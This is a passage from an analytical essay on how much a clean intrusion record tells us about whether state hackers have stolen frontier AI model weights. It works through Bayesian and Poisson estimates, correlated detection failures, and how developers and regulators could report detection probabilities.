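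Distillation can also hide a theft. If a foreign company released a model that behaved much like an American one, investigators might once have suspected stolen weights. Now they would also have to consider distillation, probably first.

### What silence proves about one firm

Let π be the chance, before anyone looks at the record, that a top-tier actor has broken into a particular firm at some point. Assume that there was at most one such intrusion and that the firm never raises a false alarm. If the firm has detected nothing, Bayes' theorem gives a new chance of

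π(1 − *p*) / (1 − π*p*).

The numerator is the chance that an intrusion happened and the firm missed it. The denominator is the chance of a clean record for any reason. If the chance of an intrusion starts at an invented 30%, a clean record lowers it to 7.9% when *p* is 0.8 but only to 28.9% when *p* is 0.05.

| Chance of an intrusion before seeing the record | After a clean record, *p* = 0.8 | After a clean record, *p* = 0.5 | After a clean record, *p* = 0.05 |
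|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 7.9% | 17.6% | 28.9% |
| 60% | 23.1% | 42.9% | 58.8% |

If an AI developer detects only 5% of top-tier intrusions (*p* = 0.05), a sceptic who put the chance of such an intrusion at 5% and a pessimist who put it at 60% will disagree almost as much after seeing the developer's clean record as before. For a clean record to lower an estimate of 30% to 5%, the developer would need to detect about 88% of top-tier intrusions.

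The starting figure has to come from other evidence, such as how much a state would want the weights and how good the firm's defences are. RAND's figure of 80% is the chance that one method works if a top-tier actor tries it. It is unsuitable as a starting point because it doesn't account for whether anyone has tried or whether an intruder who got in could then copy the weights.

### A hundred clean firm-years

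Pooling several firms gives a clean record more weight. Suppose twenty developers have kept records for five years, or 100 firm-years, and none has a known top-tier intrusion. If known intrusions follow a Poisson process, the chance of a clean record over *N* firm-years is exp(−λ₅*p*₅*N*). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is

λ₅ = 3.0 / (*p*₅*N*).

| Detection probability | 95% upper limit on intrusions per firm per year | Equivalent for an average firm |
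|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | Once in 33 years |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | Once in 17 years |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | Once in 20 months |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | Three times a year |

A top-tier intrusion every other year would make SL3 inadequate. With perfect detection, 100 clean firm-years rule out that rate beyond any serious doubt. With a detection probability *p*₅ of 0.05, the same 100 firm-years don't quite rule it out at the 95% level. Lowering the upper limit to 0.03 intrusions per firm-year would take 2,000 clean firm-years, or a century of records from the twenty developers.

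The record still provides some evidence when *p*₅ is 0.05. It would be clean 95% of the time if intrusions happened once a century and 8% of the time if they happened every other year, so a clean record favours the lower rate by about 12 to 1. That is far stronger evidence than any single firm's record could provide. If *p*₅ is 0.01, the ratio is only 1.6 to 1.

### Twenty clean firms are not twenty tests

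These calculations treat each firm as a separate chance to catch an intruder. But developers may buy similar monitoring tools, and an actor who learns to evade a tool at one firm can evade it at the others. The network equipment that hid BRICKSTORM, for example, would be equally hard to monitor at every victim.

Suppose one actor uses the same method to break into all twenty developers, and each has a 5% chance of detecting it. If those chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one developer detects the method. If either all of them detect it or none do, the chance is 5%. A clean record from all twenty would therefore be mildly surprising in the first case but expected in the second, even though every developer has had an intruder.

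Shared failure also reduces the effective amount of data. In the extreme case where each campaign hits every developer and they all succeed or fail together, five years of records from twenty firms amount to five years from one. The upper limit is then 0.6 campaigns a year even with perfect detection, and 12 a year if *p*₅ is 0.05. Real intrusions probably fall between this extreme and full independence. AI may bring them closer to the extreme, since El Español reports that the hackers who allegedly entered the American agencies used AI tools to find flaws faster and get into many targets at once. But shared tools can also help the defenders, because once one firm recognises the method, the rest can search for it.

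A second reason clean firms add less than they seem to is that we don't know *p*₅. If it is similar everywhere, each additional clean record is partly evidence that it is low. Suppose each firm has a 30% chance of having had a top-tier intruder, and *p*₅ is the same at every firm and equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.01. A firm's record is then clean with probability 0.85 if *p*₅ is 0.5 and 0.997 if it is 0.01, so each clean firm multiplies the odds that detection is poor by 0.997/0.85, or about 1.17.

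| Firms checked, all clean | Chance that *p*₅ is 0.01 | Chance that a given clean firm has had an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 24.2% |
| 5 | 69% | 26.0% |
| 10 | 83% | 27.7% |
| 20 | 96% | 29.3% |

The first firm's clean record lowers the chance that it has had intruders from 30% to 24.2%. As the other firms turn out to have clean records too, that chance rises back to almost 30%. If 30% of firms have had intruders and detection works half the time, about three of the twenty should have found one. None has, so it is more likely that detection doesn't work, in which case the first firm's clean record is little evidence that it has had no intruders.

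The example exaggerates the effect because it fixes the chance of an intrusion at 30%, so a clean record can only change our view of detection. Now suppose the chance of an intrusion is also uncertain, and is equally likely to be 30% or 3%. Together with the two possibilities for detection, this gives four combinations, each with a 25% chance before we see the record.

| Share of firms that have had an intruder | *p*₅ | Chance before | Chance after 20 clean records |
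|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 25% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 0.01 | 25% | 34.7% |
| 3% | 0.5 | 25% | 27.2% |
| 3% | 0.01 | 25% | 36.6% |

Twenty clean records almost rule out frequent intrusions combined with good detection, but they barely distinguish among the other three combinations of intrusion frequency and detection quality. They are weak evidence that intrusions are rare, lowering the chance that they are frequent from 50% to 36%, and somewhat stronger evidence that detection is poor, raising that chance from 50% to 71%. For any one firm, the chance of having had an intruder falls from 16.5% to about 12%.

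### Is the claim of hidden theft unfalsifiable?

A sceptic could object that, by this reasoning, no evidence could count against the claim of hidden theft, because finding an intruder would show that states are stealing weights and finding nothing would show that the thieves are too good to catch.

But in the formula for a single firm, 1 − *p* can't be greater than 1, so a clean record can't raise the estimated chance of an intrusion. It lowers the estimate unless *p* is zero, in which case the estimate stays the same. Somebody who starts at 5% and believes an intrusion would never be detected should stay at 5%. Anyone who takes the lack of evidence as a sign of the thieves' skill has already assumed that a theft took place.

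In the twenty-firm example, the chance rises from 24.2% to 29.3% but never goes above the original 30%, so the rise is not an exception. The other firms' records only take away some of the reassurance the first firm's record seemed to give.

The sceptic is right that a low detection rate can't justify confidence that theft has happened, but it does make a clean record a poor reason for confidence either way. Anyone who thinks theft is likely needs separate reasons, which other people can challenge.

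Some evidence would count against theft, such as a low limit on how much data could have left the network, since weights are large files. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and the developer can show that its equipment never let more than one gigabyte a day leave the systems that held them. Copying the whole model over the network would have taken about five and a half years. If the model is a year old, a remote thief can't have taken all of it, although an insider could still have carried out a copy on a disk.

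A clean record is also better evidence when it comes from a search that could have found an intrusion. If a leak exposed a hacking group's tools, and a developer with complete logs from the period when they were in use found no trace of them, that would be good evidence against an intrusion by that group using those tools. A hacking unit's files might also list its failed attempts to break into the developer.

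The behaviour of possible beneficiaries is weaker evidence, but it can still be more informative than a clean record. In an invented example, a foreign laboratory has a 40% chance of running a large distillation campaign against a model if it already has the weights, and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Discovering such a campaign would halve the odds that the laboratory had the weights. A 30% chance would fall to 17.6%, compared with 28.9% after a clean record with *p* at 0.05. The campaign would be better evidence about the laboratory than about its state, which might keep stolen weights from its own companies.

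We learn much less from the absence of a pirated product. In a short forum post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that thieves would not make money by offering a stolen model to the public. Russia, he says, lacks the computing infrastructure to compete with OpenAI on price. He allows for an exception if the model had never been publicly available. If he is right, a state with stolen weights would usually have no commercial reason to reveal them, so we shouldn't expect to see a copy on sale even if a theft took place.

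Someone who dismissed all of these findings as tricks by the thieves would hold an unfalsifiable belief. The fault would be in how that person treats evidence, because one can accept a low *p* and still take a data cap or a thorough search into account.

### How to report an estimate

An estimate should show how much of it comes from the record and how much from assumptions about detection. It should give a separate rate for each tier, the assumed values of *p*, the resulting range, and the value of *p* at which the security decision would change. The table below does this for an invented group of twenty developers over five years.

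| Tier | Known intrusions in 100 firm-years | Assumed *p* | Range for the true rate, per firm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2 | 24 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.17 to 0.51 |
| OC3 | 4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.02 to 0.34 |
| OC4 | 1 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.001 to 1.1 |
| OC5 | 0 | 0.01 to 0.2 | 0 to 3.0 |

The low end of each range combines the lower 95% limit on the known rate with the highest assumed *p*, and the high end combines the upper limit with the lowest *p*. For OC5, the range runs from zero to the one-sided limit used above. If the counts come from public reports rather than the developers' own files, the recording probability should replace *p*.

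A single average over these tiers would be 0.29 known intrusions per firm per year. It looks precise because amateurs and small-time criminals account for most of it. The separate ranges show that the data provide a fair amount of information about those groups but very little about the most capable states.

The number of lower-tier intrusions a developer reports also helps a reader judge its monitoring. Suppose a firm of this kind would normally suffer three opportunistic intrusions a year and detect 80% of them. Over five years it should detect about twelve. If it reports none at any tier, either its defences are exceptionally good or it isn't monitoring for intrusions. Its clean record at OC5 therefore deserves less trust than that of a firm that detected a dozen opportunistic intrusions.

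To find the value of *p* at which the decision changes, the developer first has to choose the highest rate of top-tier intrusions it would tolerate, *T*. A clean record over *N* firm-years rules out rates above *T*, at the 95% level, only if *p*₅ is at least

*p*\* = 3.0 / (*NT*).

With 100 firm-years and a tolerance of one intrusion every ten years, *p*\* is 0.30. A developer that would forgo stronger defences only if it could rule out a higher rate should therefore build them unless it can defend a detection probability of at least 30%. If it would tolerate one intrusion every two years, *p*\* falls to 0.06. If it would tolerate only one a century, no value of *p*₅ is high enough, because even perfect detection leaves the upper limit at 0.03 a year. The report should also give the result for the case where the twenty firms succeed or fail together, which makes *N* effectively 5, so that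 the record can't rule out even one intrusion every two years.

Reporting *p*\* makes red-team tests more useful, because the upper limit the tests put on *p*₅ is sometimes enough to settle the decision. Suppose defenders catch 10% of testers, and one in ten of the intrusions they miss is discovered another way. If top-tier actors are no easier to catch than the testers, *p*₅ is at most 0.19. Whatever its exact value, it is then below the 0.30 the developer needs, so the clean record can't justify keeping weaker defences.

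Outsiders will get these figures only if somebody collects them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compares four ways to improve developers' security. It rates self-regulation lowest for the level of security achieved, because that approach relies on market forces and developers would adopt protections unevenly. The three stricter options all include incident reporting, but only government-enforced standards include independent government penetration tests, in which officials try to break in.

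A duty to report incidents makes detected intrusions more likely to be recorded, but it can't reveal intrusions that nobody noticed. Penetration tests show how often defenders notice an intruder. If regulators required only incident reports, every developer could truthfully report zero top-tier intrusions each year, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the reason was good defences or poor detection.
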